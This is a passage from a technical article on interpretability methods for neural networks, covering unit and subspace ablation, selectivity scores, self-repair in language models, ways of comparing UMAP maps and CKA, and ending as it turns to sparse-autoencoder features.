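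### Why removing a cluster affects only some tasks

The 2019 experiment showed that removing a cluster harms related tasks, but not how the cluster supports them. Driscoll and colleagues studied this using 15 of the tasks. They divided each task into periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding, and measured every unit's variance in each period. They then used hierarchical clustering to group both the units and the periods. Periods that required a similar computation usually fell into the same group, even if they belonged to different tasks.

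To see what the clusters do, they looked for fixed points. A network's state is the list of all its activations at one moment, and a fixed point is a state that stays the same as long as the inputs do. In these networks, leaving out noise, a fixed point *h* satisfies

*h* = σ(*W*ᵣₑ꜀*h* + *W*ᵢₙ*u* + *b*)

where *u* is the input, *W*ᵣₑ꜀ contains the weights between recurrent units, *W*ᵢₙ contains the weights from the inputs, *b* contains the biases and σ is the activation rule. The state around a fixed point may move towards it or away from it. Two stable points can store a choice between two categories, and a ring of them can store any direction on a circle, because the state stays wherever on the ring the stimulus left it. Driscoll and colleagues call such a recurring pattern of movement a dynamical motif, and found that different tasks share them. For example, several tasks that require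 remembering a direction use the same ring.

The equation also suggests why removing a cluster can do limited damage. The removal deletes some terms from the sum *W*ᵣₑ꜀*h*. If the cluster's units are almost inactive at a particular fixed point, those terms were already close to zero, and the point hardly moves. Training penalised high activity, so units tended to be active only when they were useful.

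Driscoll and colleagues give six examples of removal, all from one network with 128 units:

| Clusters removed | Tasks harmed | What changed inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | Those with a delayed response | The ring of stored directions no longer turned far enough to drive the outputs |
| Anti stimulus | Those that require the opposite direction | Fixed points moved in a memory task with an "anti" rule but hardly at all in the ordinary version |
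| First type of signal | Those that rely on it | Fixed points moved in decisions based on the first type but not the second |
| Second type of signal | Those that rely on it | The reverse |
| Category memory | Those that require remembering a category | Fixed points moved in a category task but not in one that requires remembering a direction |
| Direction memory | Those that require remembering a direction | The reverse |

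The last four rows form two double dissociations. In the first row, the network without the delayed-response cluster still processed the stimulus almost normally and failed only when it had to respond. A drop in accuracy alone would not have shown which stage of the task was affected.

The boundaries of the clusters are less certain. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for dividing the tree into clusters is arbitrary, and they combined two neighbouring clusters for the two memory examples. They also do not describe removing random units. Removing different clusters harmed different sets of tasks, which partly makes up for this because general damage would not have such varied effects. But removing random sets of the same size would show how unusual such selective damage is.

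An experiment that removed no units also supports their account. They trained networks on some of the tasks, then taught each network a new one by adjusting only the weights from that task's rule signal and freezing the rest. The new task was to remember a direction and then point the opposite way. Networks that had learned one task with opposite directions and another with memory learned it about as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction were much slower. We would expect this result if the motifs are reusable parts.

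### Ablation effect selectivity

Meyes and colleagues worked in the other direction. Instead of finding clusters and removing them, they removed units one at a time and coloured the unit-level map by the result. Their score, ablation effect selectivity, has the same form as activational selectivity:

AES = (Δₘₐₓ − Δₑₗₛₑ) / (Δₘₐₓ + Δₑₗₛₑ)

Here Δₘₐₓ is the largest change in accuracy for any class, and Δₑₗₛₑ is the average change for the other classes. For example, if removing a unit changes accuracy by 3 percentage points for one class and by an average of 1 point for the others, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

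The formula works for activational selectivity and fractional task variance because ReLU activations and variances are never negative. Changes in accuracy can be. With a gain of 3 points for one class, the score behaves as follows:

| Average change for the other classes | AES |
|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 5 |
| −2.9 | 59 |
| −3 | undefined, set to 0 |
| −4 | −7 |

Between −2.9 and −4, the score jumps from 59 to 0 and then to −7, although the unit's effect changes only slightly. Meyes and colleagues rescaled positive and negative scores separately, dividing each by the largest score of the same sign. This fits the colours into the range from 0 to 1 but doesn't solve the problem. If one unit scores 59, a unit that scores 1 because it affects only a single class is scaled to 0.02 and looks almost colourless.

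"Highest" is also ambiguous when removal lowers the accuracy for every class. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points for trousers and by 1 point for each of the other nine classes. If the highest change is the largest in size, the score is (−10 + 1) / (−10 − 1) = 0.82, the same as for a unit whose removal improves trousers by 10 points and the rest by 1. If it is the largest number, Δₘₐₓ is −1, the change for one of the classes that were hardly affected. Dividing by |Δₘₐₓ| + |Δₑₗₛₑ| would keep the score between −1 and 1, but colouring the map by the change for one class in percentage points would be simpler.

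The score also doesn't reflect the size of the effect. Each class has about 1,000 test images, but a unit gets a score of 1 even if removing it corrects the classification of a single image and changes nothing else.

On the Fashion-MNIST map, almost three times as many neurons had their most selective effect on trousers as on pullovers. Removing any of the neurons associated with trousers lowered accuracy, while removing a few of those associated with pullovers raised it. Meyes and colleagues suggest that ablation could be used to improve a trained network. With more than 1,000 units to try, removing some will improve accuracy on the test images by chance, so any improvement would need to be checked on new images.

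The clusters of units with similar ablation effects differed from the clusters with similar activations or selectivity. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure describes a unit's role. This is plausible, because activation and selectivity don't measure where a unit's output goes. But some of the difference could come from the unstable score alone, or from the fact that all neurons in a kernel share one ablation result while their activations vary. The maps alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

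### Nine correlations

Meyes and colleagues also tested whether a class's difficulty is related to its number of specialised units or its sensitivity to ablation. They calculated three correlations for each network across the ten classes. The neighbourhood hit in the table comes from a map of the original images, not of the activations.

| Quantities compared | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
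|---|---|---|---|
| Error before ablation and change in accuracy after it | 0.26 (*p* = 0.47) | 0.60 (*p* = 0.07) | 0.48 (*p* = 0.16) |
| Number of units selective for the class and its neighbourhood hit | 0.28 (*p* = 0.44) | 0.30 (*p* = 0.40) | 0.61 (*p* = 0.06) |
| Number of units whose removal mainly affects the class and its neighbourhood hit | −0.31 (*p* = 0.38) | 0.50 (*p* = 0.14) | 0.68 (*p* = 0.03) |

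Only one of the nine *p* values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If none of these quantities were related and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such value would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The same comparison gives a negative correlation for MNIST. Meyes and colleagues warn that ten classes are a small sample, but they describe the correlation of 0.61 as confirmed. The results are better treated as hypotheses to test on a dataset with more classes.

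### Redundant units

Removing units one at a time can miss a function that several units share, as in the invented network where A and B both identify sevens and either is enough. One remedy is to remove the whole group, and another is to leave only that group active and test whether it is enough. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, tried both tests on clusters in a network of spiking units trained on 12 tasks. In the invented network, leaving only A active would show that A can identify sevens, even though removing it changes nothing.

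A more systematic remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory. The researcher removes all the units one by one in a random order, records how much the accuracy falls at each removal, and averages each unit's results over many orders. With A, B and C, removing the first of A and B causes no loss, and removing the second causes the whole loss. A and B each come second in half the orders, so each gets half the credit, and C gets none.

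This takes many more measurements than removing each unit once. With 100 random orders, the 1,024 fully connected units in the Meyes network would require more than 100,000 accuracy tests. For a proposed group, comparing the effect of removing all its members at once to the sum of their separate effects takes fewer tests. If the joint effect is much larger, the members can probably substitute for one another.

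### Selective and active units that don't matter

Meyes and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Ari Morcos and others that units with high class selectivity aren't necessarily more important for the overall task than those with low selectivity. This is a reason not to assume that a cluster of selective units is important just because its members are easy to describe.

However, the finding concerns accuracy on the whole task. If trousers are one class in ten, a unit that matters only for trousers can't affect total accuracy much, since misclassifying 20% of the trousers lowers it by only 2 percentage points. A group could be essential for its own class and still rank low on this measure, so accuracy for each class is the better test.

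Activity is an equally unreliable guide, because a unit's effect also depends on its outgoing weights. But in a ReLU network without recurrent connections, if a unit already outputs zero for an image, setting it to zero can't change the network's answer for that image. Zeroing units that output zero for all sevens therefore can't change its answer for any seven. A map coloured by activation can rule out units as candidates, even though it can't show which of the remaining ones matter.

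### The microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a more general objection in 2017. They simulated an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely, and disabled its transistors one at a time to see which of three video games would still start. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. These transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the result that they are specialised for that one. Removing units can therefore correctly identify which ones a behaviour depends on and still suggest the wrong function for them.

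The same could happen in an image classifier. A group whose removal harms only the recognition of sevens might detect a horizontal stroke at the top of the image. Fives also have this stroke, but the network can recognise them without it. Calling the units a group for sevens would describe the damage accurately but misstate what they compute.

This mistake is less likely when many tasks share components. If removing a cluster harms every task that requires the opposite direction and no others, the cluster's function is better described as reversing the direction than as performing any single task. Ten classes of clothing allow fewer such comparisons because they were not designed to share known components.

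It also helps to check what information a network retains after part of it is removed. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, 2026), recurrent networks learned to choose between goods that differed in quantity and, in some tasks, in the probability of receiving them. When the researchers removed all the recurrent connections, the networks could no longer choose, but their activations still contained information about the value of each option. The networks therefore needed the recurrent connections to compare values but not to calculate them, which the failed choices alone could not have shown.

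## How the maps change after units are removed

Accuracy after ablation shows which classes the network recognizes less well, but not where in the network the damage arises. To find the source, Meyes and colleagues ran the test images through damaged networks and drew new image-level maps of every layer.

### Half of the first layer removed

They did this for the Kuzushiji-MNIST network after disabling half the kernels of its first convolutional layer. This ablation lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for class 1 (the syllable *ki*) but only 0.4 for class 2 (*su*). Black dots on the new maps mark the images that the network misclassified because of the ablation, most of which belong to class 1.

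The neighbourhood hit hardly changed in the hidden layers, but it changed clearly in the output layer, where the misclassified images no longer formed separate clusters. The other two networks behaved similarly.

Meyes and colleagues conclude that the ablation distorted the representation of class 1 and that the distortion grew from layer to layer. They suggest that features that strongly distinguish classes survived, perhaps because the network stores them redundantly, while subtler ones were lost. This is plausible, but a score that stays level through the hidden layers doesn't show a growing distortion. Comparing each layer's activations before and after the ablation would test whether the distortion grew.

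Class 2 formed a single cluster at the output of the intact network but was split at the output of the damaged one. Meyes and colleagues infer that the damaged network could no longer represent what the different shapes of this character have in common, though it still classified them almost as well. The split could also come from UMAP, which sometimes divides a class in one run and not in another. Each map shows only one damaged network, and removing a different random half of the kernels might have harmed other classes.

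They also state that ablation affects the network as a whole, because single units mostly keep their relative positions in the activation space. But they mapped only images after ablation and didn't redraw the map of units, so they had no evidence about the units' positions. They may have meant the images, which did mostly keep neighbours of their own class in the hidden layers. Even so, an ablation that harms class 1 so much more than class 2 has quite a selective effect.

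### Why a map can stay intact while accuracy falls

Suppose a layer describes each image by one number, which is close to −1 for the first class and close to +1 for the second. The next layer chooses the first class if the number is below 0 and the second if it is above. Part of this number comes from a unit that outputs 5 for every image and has a weight of −0.3, so it always contributes −1.5. Removing the unit moves every image up by 1.5:

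| Class | Before | After | Answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0.5 | Second class (wrong) |
| Second | +1 | 2.5 | Second class (right) |

If the classes are equally common, half the images are now misclassified. But the distances between images haven't changed, so every image keeps its nearest neighbours. The neighbourhood hit therefore stays the same, and the UMAP map should too.

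A shift alone doesn't easily explain why the output layer changed so much more than the hidden layers. Another possibility is that the hidden layers still separate the classes, but in a way the output layer doesn't use. In the invented network with units A, B and C, for example, B and C still separate sevens from zeros in the hidden-layer map after A is removed, but neither feeds the output.

Pruning caused a similar shift in a network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned 80% of the weights in every layer and retrained the rest. The average score per class (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.542 to 0.271. The network uses batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. In a few channels of the first layer, the stored mean was wrong by up to 0.77 standard deviations,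 which shifted the channel for every input. Recalculating the stored values from unlabelled data, without changing any weights, raised the score to 0.502, and correcting only the means produced the same gain. On a second dataset, the same repair recovered only 38% of the loss, so pruning had probably also destroyed useful information there.

Activations can also shrink. If pruning reduces their variance by 10% in each of 25 layers, only 7% of the original variance remains after the last layer. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, removed 80% of the weights from ResNeXt-101, an image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet dropped below 4.1%. They raised it to 78.9% by restoring the variance, again without updating any trained weight. If all activations shrank by the same factor, nearest neighbours would not change, so a map could look normal even though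 the network had almost stopped working. In practice the shrinking is uneven. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) describes pruned networks in which some channels are nearly constant while others remain active.

Both repairs concern pruned weights and networks with batch normalisation, which Meyes and colleagues don't list among their layers. But the repairs show that a network can lose much of its accuracy without losing the information it needs.

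### Units that cannot change

On a unit-level map, the removed units collapse into one tight cluster, like any other units that never fire. It is better to leave them out of both maps, so the comparison covers only units that still work.

Units in later layers may move on the map because their inputs have changed. Units in earlier layers and the remaining units in the damaged layer keep exactly the same columns in the activation matrix, because information in a feed-forward network travels only towards the output. If their points move, the movement comes from the embedding.

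These units make a good control. If the columns of the Meyes matrix are divided among the layers as the architecture suggests, removing half of the third convolutional layer would leave 15,968 of the 17,280 columns (92%) unchanged. Suppose 95% of these points move a distance of less than 2 between the two maps. Then a move of 1.5 by a later unit is not unusual, but a unit that moves 6 probably responds differently after the removal.

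Some of the control's movement is random, because runs with identical settings differ slightly, as *Joint Characterization of Multiscale Information in High Dimensional Data* (2021) notes for t-SNE. The rest can occur because changed units shift the positions of their unchanged neighbours. Redrawing the intact network's map with a new random seed separates the two effects, because all the movement between those two maps is random.

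The control doesn't work in recurrent networks such as those of Driscoll and colleagues, because removing one unit may change any of the others.

### Four ways to compare two maps

Meyes and colleagues drew separate maps from a common starting layout and aligned them with Procrustes analysis. This method is simple, but each map reflects only the distances within one network, so it can't show that all the images have shifted.

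A researcher can instead keep the map of the intact network and place the new points in it. UMAP software often supports this, including the R version that Melville documents in *The Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) Method for Dimensionality Reduction*. The old points stay where they are, and each new point goes near the old points it most resembles. In the example, the first class has moved to 0.5, which is closer to the old second class at +1 than to its own old position at −1. Its images therefore land in the wrong cluster, which matches the network's mistakes. However, a fixed map has no place for new patterns, so if an ablation produces activations unlike any in the intact network, they still end up among the old points.

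A joint embedding puts the activations from before and after the ablation into one matrix and draws a single map. For the Meyes network, this map would have 19,968 points for images or 34,560 for units. Each unchanged unit appears twice with identical columns, so its two points should almost coincide, and the gap between them measures the noise directly. But if the ablation substantially changes the activations for every image, the map may separate into a "before" half and an "after" half, whose relative position means little.

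*Unsupervised Manifold Alignment with Joint Multidimensional Scaling* (2022) maps two datasets into a common space without requiring known matches between their points. It measures success by the share of points that lie closer to a given point than its true match does. This measure is still useful after an ablation, when the matches are known, and should be close to zero for an unchanged unit on a joint map.

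Linked embeddings draw two maps at the same time and discourage matching points from moving apart. AlignedUMAP does this using a list of datasets and a set of "relations" that specify which points correspond (umap-learn, *How to use AlignedUMAP*). An example in umap-learn's *AlignedUMAP for Time Varying Data* follows members of the US Congress from one term to the next by their votes. *IRIS* (2026), which presents a different way of mapping data over time, describes AlignedUMAP as penalising the movement of individual items. In CZ Biohub's *grassp.tl.aligned_umap*, the alignment_regularisation setting controls the strength of the penalty and defaults to 0.002. A stronger penalty makes the maps easier to compare but can hide real changes, so the distance a unit moves depends partly on this setting.

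M-PHATE could also treat the intact and damaged networks as two epochs, which would leave units that respond very differently freer to move.

The four approaches would show the shifted classes differently:

| Approach | Appearance of the shifted classes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maps, aligned | Two clusters, as before | Misses shifts that affect all images |
| New points in a fixed map | Both classes in the old second cluster | No place for new patterns |
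| One joint map | Four clusters, two before and two after | The halves may drift apart |
| Linked maps | Two clusters, as before | The penalty suppresses movement |

For an image-level map, the fixed version is probably the most useful of these, because later layers still apply the weights they learned for the positions from before the removal. For a unit-level map, a joint embedding has the advantage of showing how noisy it is.

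### Measuring the change without a map

All these maps fail to preserve some neighbours, so a researcher should also compare the activations themselves. The simplest measure is the share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that stay the same after the ablation. When comparing units, this share must be exactly 1 if only unchanged units are included, so calculating it is a quick way to check for programming errors.

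Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, summarises a whole layer in one number. It first measures how similar every pair of images is in each network. If *x*ᵢ is the list of activations for image *i* and *x̄* is the average list over all images, the similarity is

*K*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) · (*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)

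where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The same calculation for the damaged network gives a second table, *L*. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

A value of 1 means the tables are identical up to scale. The shifted classes score 1, because subtracting the average removes the shift. Activations that all shrink by the same factor also score 1.

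CKA can stay high even when a layer loses all information about the classes. Suppose one unit distinguishes the classes and another responds more strongly to the thickness of the lines:

| Image | Before | After removing the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| First class, thin | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) |
| First class, thick | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Second class, thin | (1, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Second class, thick | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |

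After the removal, the layer's activations no longer separate the classes, but CKA is still 0.99 because thickness accounts for most of the variation. CKNNA, a variant in *RL's Razor* (2025), counts only pairs of images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. This makes it more sensitive to local changes, but it also subtracts the average and so misses shifts. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) also quotes a warning that CKA can be misleadingly high even between two random networks, and uses a corrected version.

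To find out whether a change affects the answer, a researcher can measure it along the directions that the classifier uses. Let *h* be an image's activations in the last hidden layer before the ablation and *h*′ its activations afterwards. If *w*₁ contains the output weights for the correct class and *w*₂ those for a competing class, the correct class's lead changes by

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) · (*h*′ − *h*)

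The network makes a mistake if this change turns the lead negative. In the shifted example, the lead for images of the first class fell by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5. In the table above, every image's lead falls from 1 to 0. This calculation is exact only for the last hidden layer. For earlier layers, the effect of a change also depends on the layers between them and the output.

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of removing half the layers from three language models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed, but CKA between the hidden activations of the pruned and original models stayed high. In one test of Llama3-8B, the pruned model's last layer most closely resembled layer 24 of the original when activations were averaged over the text, but only layer 9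 at the token where the model gives its answer.

In the original Llama3-8B, the correct option's lead over the best wrong one, measured at every layer, was negative until about layer 18 and then turned positive. In heavily pruned models, the lead never turned positive. This explains the pruned models' failure much better than the average CKA does.

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, pruned several image models and found that accuracy and CKA with the original model fell together, though accuracy fell more steeply. CKA often stayed above 0.8 at 40% sparsity. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) used CKA to predict which layers a vision network could lose. It compared the activations entering and leaving a block of layers in the intact network, and the result had a correlation of about 0.9 with the damage from removing that block. CKA may therefore help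 choose what to remove, but it doesn't show whether the damaged network still works.

### Compensation by later layers

Later units sometimes change in a way that reduces the damage. Language models use attention layers to combine information from different tokens. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one of these layers, another layer compensated. This compensation, or self-repair, differs from ordinary redundancy because the remaining components change their output, although no weights change. In the invented network where A and B both support the answer "seven", the redundancy is ordinary because B does the same thing whether A is there or not.

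Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the score of the correct next token without going through later components. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

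Some self-repair needs no backup component. Language models normally divide their activations by a measure of their overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head often reduces this size, so the remaining activations are scaled up. If the size falls by 2% and the token's score was 15, the rescaling adds about 0.3 to the score, enough to explain the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed.

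Other components do act as specific backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by ablating a group of heads and then ablating other components to see which have become more important. Ablating random groups of three heads that caused similar damage didn't reveal the same backups. Holding LayerNorm fixed made the known backups stand out more, so rescaling hadn't created them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already present in the intact model. They used true-or-false questions and varied the signal of one or two neurons that carried much of the answer. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no signal, the contribution of a later component is

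*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Suppose *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, which counts against the correct answer, and 0.5 when the signal is removed. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it seems to compensate for the loss. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at other strengths reasonably well.

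Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for "true" and "false", so their proportions may not apply to other components or tasks. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal of one or two neurons, while Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of whole heads.

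A small image classifier without LayerNorm can compensate too. Suppose a later ReLU unit receives 2 from one unit and −3 from another. Its sum is −1, so it outputs 0. If a researcher removes the second unit, the output becomes 2. The later unit may move a long way on a unit-level map, but the movement doesn't show whether the change helps the correct class. If the later unit is in the last hidden layer, the researcher can check by multiplying the change in its activation by its weight into each output unit. If the weight is 0.5 into the correct class and 0 into the others, the change adds 1 to the correct class's lead. If it is 0 into the correct class and 0.5 into the others, the change reduces the lead by 1.

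## Groups that do not line up with individual units

The groups described so far are all sets of whole units. But a network can keep two computations separate without dedicating units to either, and a unit-level map can then fail to show the division at all.

### Two units turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a network has to decide whether an image shows a seven or a zero, and whether its lines are thick or thin. Let *s* be 1 for a seven and −1 for a zero, and let *t* be 1 for thick lines and −1 for thin ones. In the simplest version of the network, unit 1 outputs *s* and unit 2 outputs *t*. In a rotated version, the weights turn these values by 45 degrees:

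unit 1 = (*s* − *t*) / √2
unit 2 = (*s* + *t*) / √2

| Image | Simple version | Rotated version | Rotated version without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick seven | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Thin seven | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Thick zero | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Thin zero | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (0, −1.41) |

The next layer can recover *s* by adding the two rotated activations and *t* by subtracting unit 1 from unit 2, dividing by √2 in each case. Both versions therefore give the same answers.

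In the simple version, removing unit 1 removes the information about the digit but not about the thickness. In the rotated version, removing unit 1 puts thin sevens and thick zeros at (0, 0), where the network has to guess both the digit and the thickness. If the four kinds of image are equally common, accuracy falls to 75% on both questions. Removing unit 2 has the same effect on the other two kinds of image, so there is no double dissociation.

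A researcher can still separate the two computations by removing a direction instead of a unit. Changing a thin seven from (1.41, 0) to (0.71, −0.71) sets *s* to 0 and leaves *t* at −1. Setting *s* to 0 for every image reduces accuracy on the digit to 50% and leaves accuracy on thickness at 100%. A set of such directions spans a subspace.

On a map of a larger layer, the rotation can erase the clusters. If 20 units follow *s* and 20 follow *t*, a map based on correlation has two tight clusters. Rotating all 40 activations can make each unit a multiple of *s* cos θ + *t* sin θ, with a different angle θ for each unit. The correlation between two units is then the cosine of the difference between their angles, so the units can form a continuous ring on the map. The rotation does not change the image-level map.

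### Superposition

The rotated network has as many units as computations, but a network in superposition represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units, by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If the first two are active together, their activations sum to (0.5, 0.87), and reading along either feature's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. This works well only if few features are active at once.

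### Searching for separate subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for subspaces whose removal produces a double dissociation. They multiply a layer's activations *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result, *z* = *Qh*, into three blocks: one for each of two tasks, and a residual for everything else. They do this at three levels, each of which includes the one before:

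| Level | What *Q* may do | Where it can separate two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Reorder the units | Each task has its own units |
| Rotation | Turn the activation space without changing distances | The tasks use directions at right angles |
| Linear map | Also stretch and shear the space, within a limit | The tasks use directions at other angles |

A rotation may not be enough. For example, if *s* moves the activations along (1, 0) and *t* moves them along (1, 1), then *h* = (*s* + *t*, *t*). The two directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can place them on separate axes. A linear map can, because the second activation is *t* and the first minus the second is *s*. The limit applies to the condition number of *Q* (its largest singular value divided by its smallest), which is 2.6 in this example. Without a limit, the map could magnify tiny differences enormously.

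In recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train *Q* together with two linear readouts, each of which must produce the correct outputs for one task from that task's block alone. The search starts with the units ranked by fractional task variance, and the linear map starts from the rotation already found. To test the result, they apply *Q* at every time step, set one block to zero, convert the activations back with the inverse of *Q* and let the network continue.

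They score the effect with a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(*D*₁, *D*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0)

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the accuracy losses on the targeted task in the two ablations, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the losses on the other task. In the earlier invented example, removing groups P and Q lowered accuracy by 37 and 35 percentage points on their own digits and by 1 point each on the other digit. The index is therefore 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34.

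### Softplus and tanh networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 recurrent units on 11 tasks from the 2019 multitask experiment, and each network exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. They then tried to separate the "anti" task from a decision about which of two stimuli is stronger.

| Division | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
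| Units chosen by training | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The index is zero whenever the larger loss on the wrong task is at least as big as the smaller loss on the right one, so the 0.00 for tanh units doesn't mean that removing them had no effect. Saha and colleagues attribute the result to collateral damage on the wrong task.

In practice, the index also can't rise much above 0.8 if an ablated network does no worse than guess. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses are correct one time in five. The softplus networks came close to 0.8, while the tanh networks remained well below it even with a linear map.

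The activation function probably matters because ReLU and softplus treat positive and negative inputs very differently, which ties the computation to individual units. Tanh hardly changes small inputs of either sign (tanh 0.3 is 0.29), so a network that works in this range can mix its units freely. This fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that clusters in tanh networks don't consist of whole units.

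In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy motion and colour signals and had to report one or the other, depending on a context signal. Neither choosing units nor rotating the space gave a score noticeably above zero, with anywhere from 2 to 50 dimensions per task. A linear map with 15 dimensions per task scored 0.28. Saha and colleagues also report average accuracies after removing each subspace:

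| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Each question has two possible answers, so without the motion subspace the networks were close to guessing about motion. Removing the residual reduced performance on both tasks about equally.

The researchers also found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal. It explained 77% of the signal's variance, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Like unit B in the invented three-unit network, the direction carried information that the network didn't depend on.

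### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also claim in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation". But their experiments on those models tested retrieval, by looking at which images or sentences were neighbours in each subspace. They did not measure what the models got wrong when a subspace was removed, and they name such behavioural tests as a next step.

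For the vision models, they trained *Q* on photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings. The training brings versions of the same scene together in the content subspace and different scenes in the same style together in the style subspace. The test set has 100 scenes in 100 styles. For each image, the researchers counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours shared its style, and divided the average for the style subspace by the average for the content subspace. They calculated a content ratio in the corresponding way. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, were:

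| Division | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Several other designs showed the same pattern, but ResNets did not. Their ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3 even with a linear map.

For the language models, each test sentence had paraphrases and counterparts with the same grammar but different words. In GPT-2 XL, neither subspace had an advantage at finding the right kind of match as the nearest neighbour when the subspaces were formed by choosing units. With a linear map, the syntax subspace's advantage was 95% of its success rate, and the meaning subspace's was 79%. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share words, which makes the result for meaning less surprising.

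### Could the training create the division?

The researcher names two functions and an algorithm searches for directions that serve them, so a flexible enough map might find a division that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this on the ten networks for motion and colour. The trained maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same singular values, which stretch the space by the same amounts but in random directions.

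The search also failed in cases where it should fail. When one task included the other's computation, or the two shared their core computation, no setting produced an index above 0.052. In Swin-Base, shuffling the labels for content and style reduced both ratios to about 1. The method also couldn't separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's class, which the content already determines.

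These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the double dissociations. However, reading two functions from two subspaces doesn't show that the network's computation is divided that way. In the rotated two-unit network, readouts could recover *s* + *t* from one unit and *s* − *t* from the other without error. Only ablation shows that this division is wrong, because removing either unit harms both answers. The results for recurrent networks are therefore much stronger evidence than those for vision and language models.

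Two details of the procedure may still favour high scores. During training, Saha and colleagues kept the version whose ablations most harmed performance on the intended tasks, though they calculated the final index on 500 new trials per task. In some settings for the vision models, the map stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, but they report good separation at many less extreme values.

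A more basic limitation is that the search only covers functions someone has thought of, whereas a unit-level map might suggest unexpected ones. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, which needs neither task labels nor inputs. It rotates the weights of neurons in a language model to find directions that strongly affect a few words and hardly affect the rest. This avoids choosing the functions in advance, but it assumes that meaningful directions affect words in this way.

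### Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders also search for directions without labels. They approximate a list of activations *x* by

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

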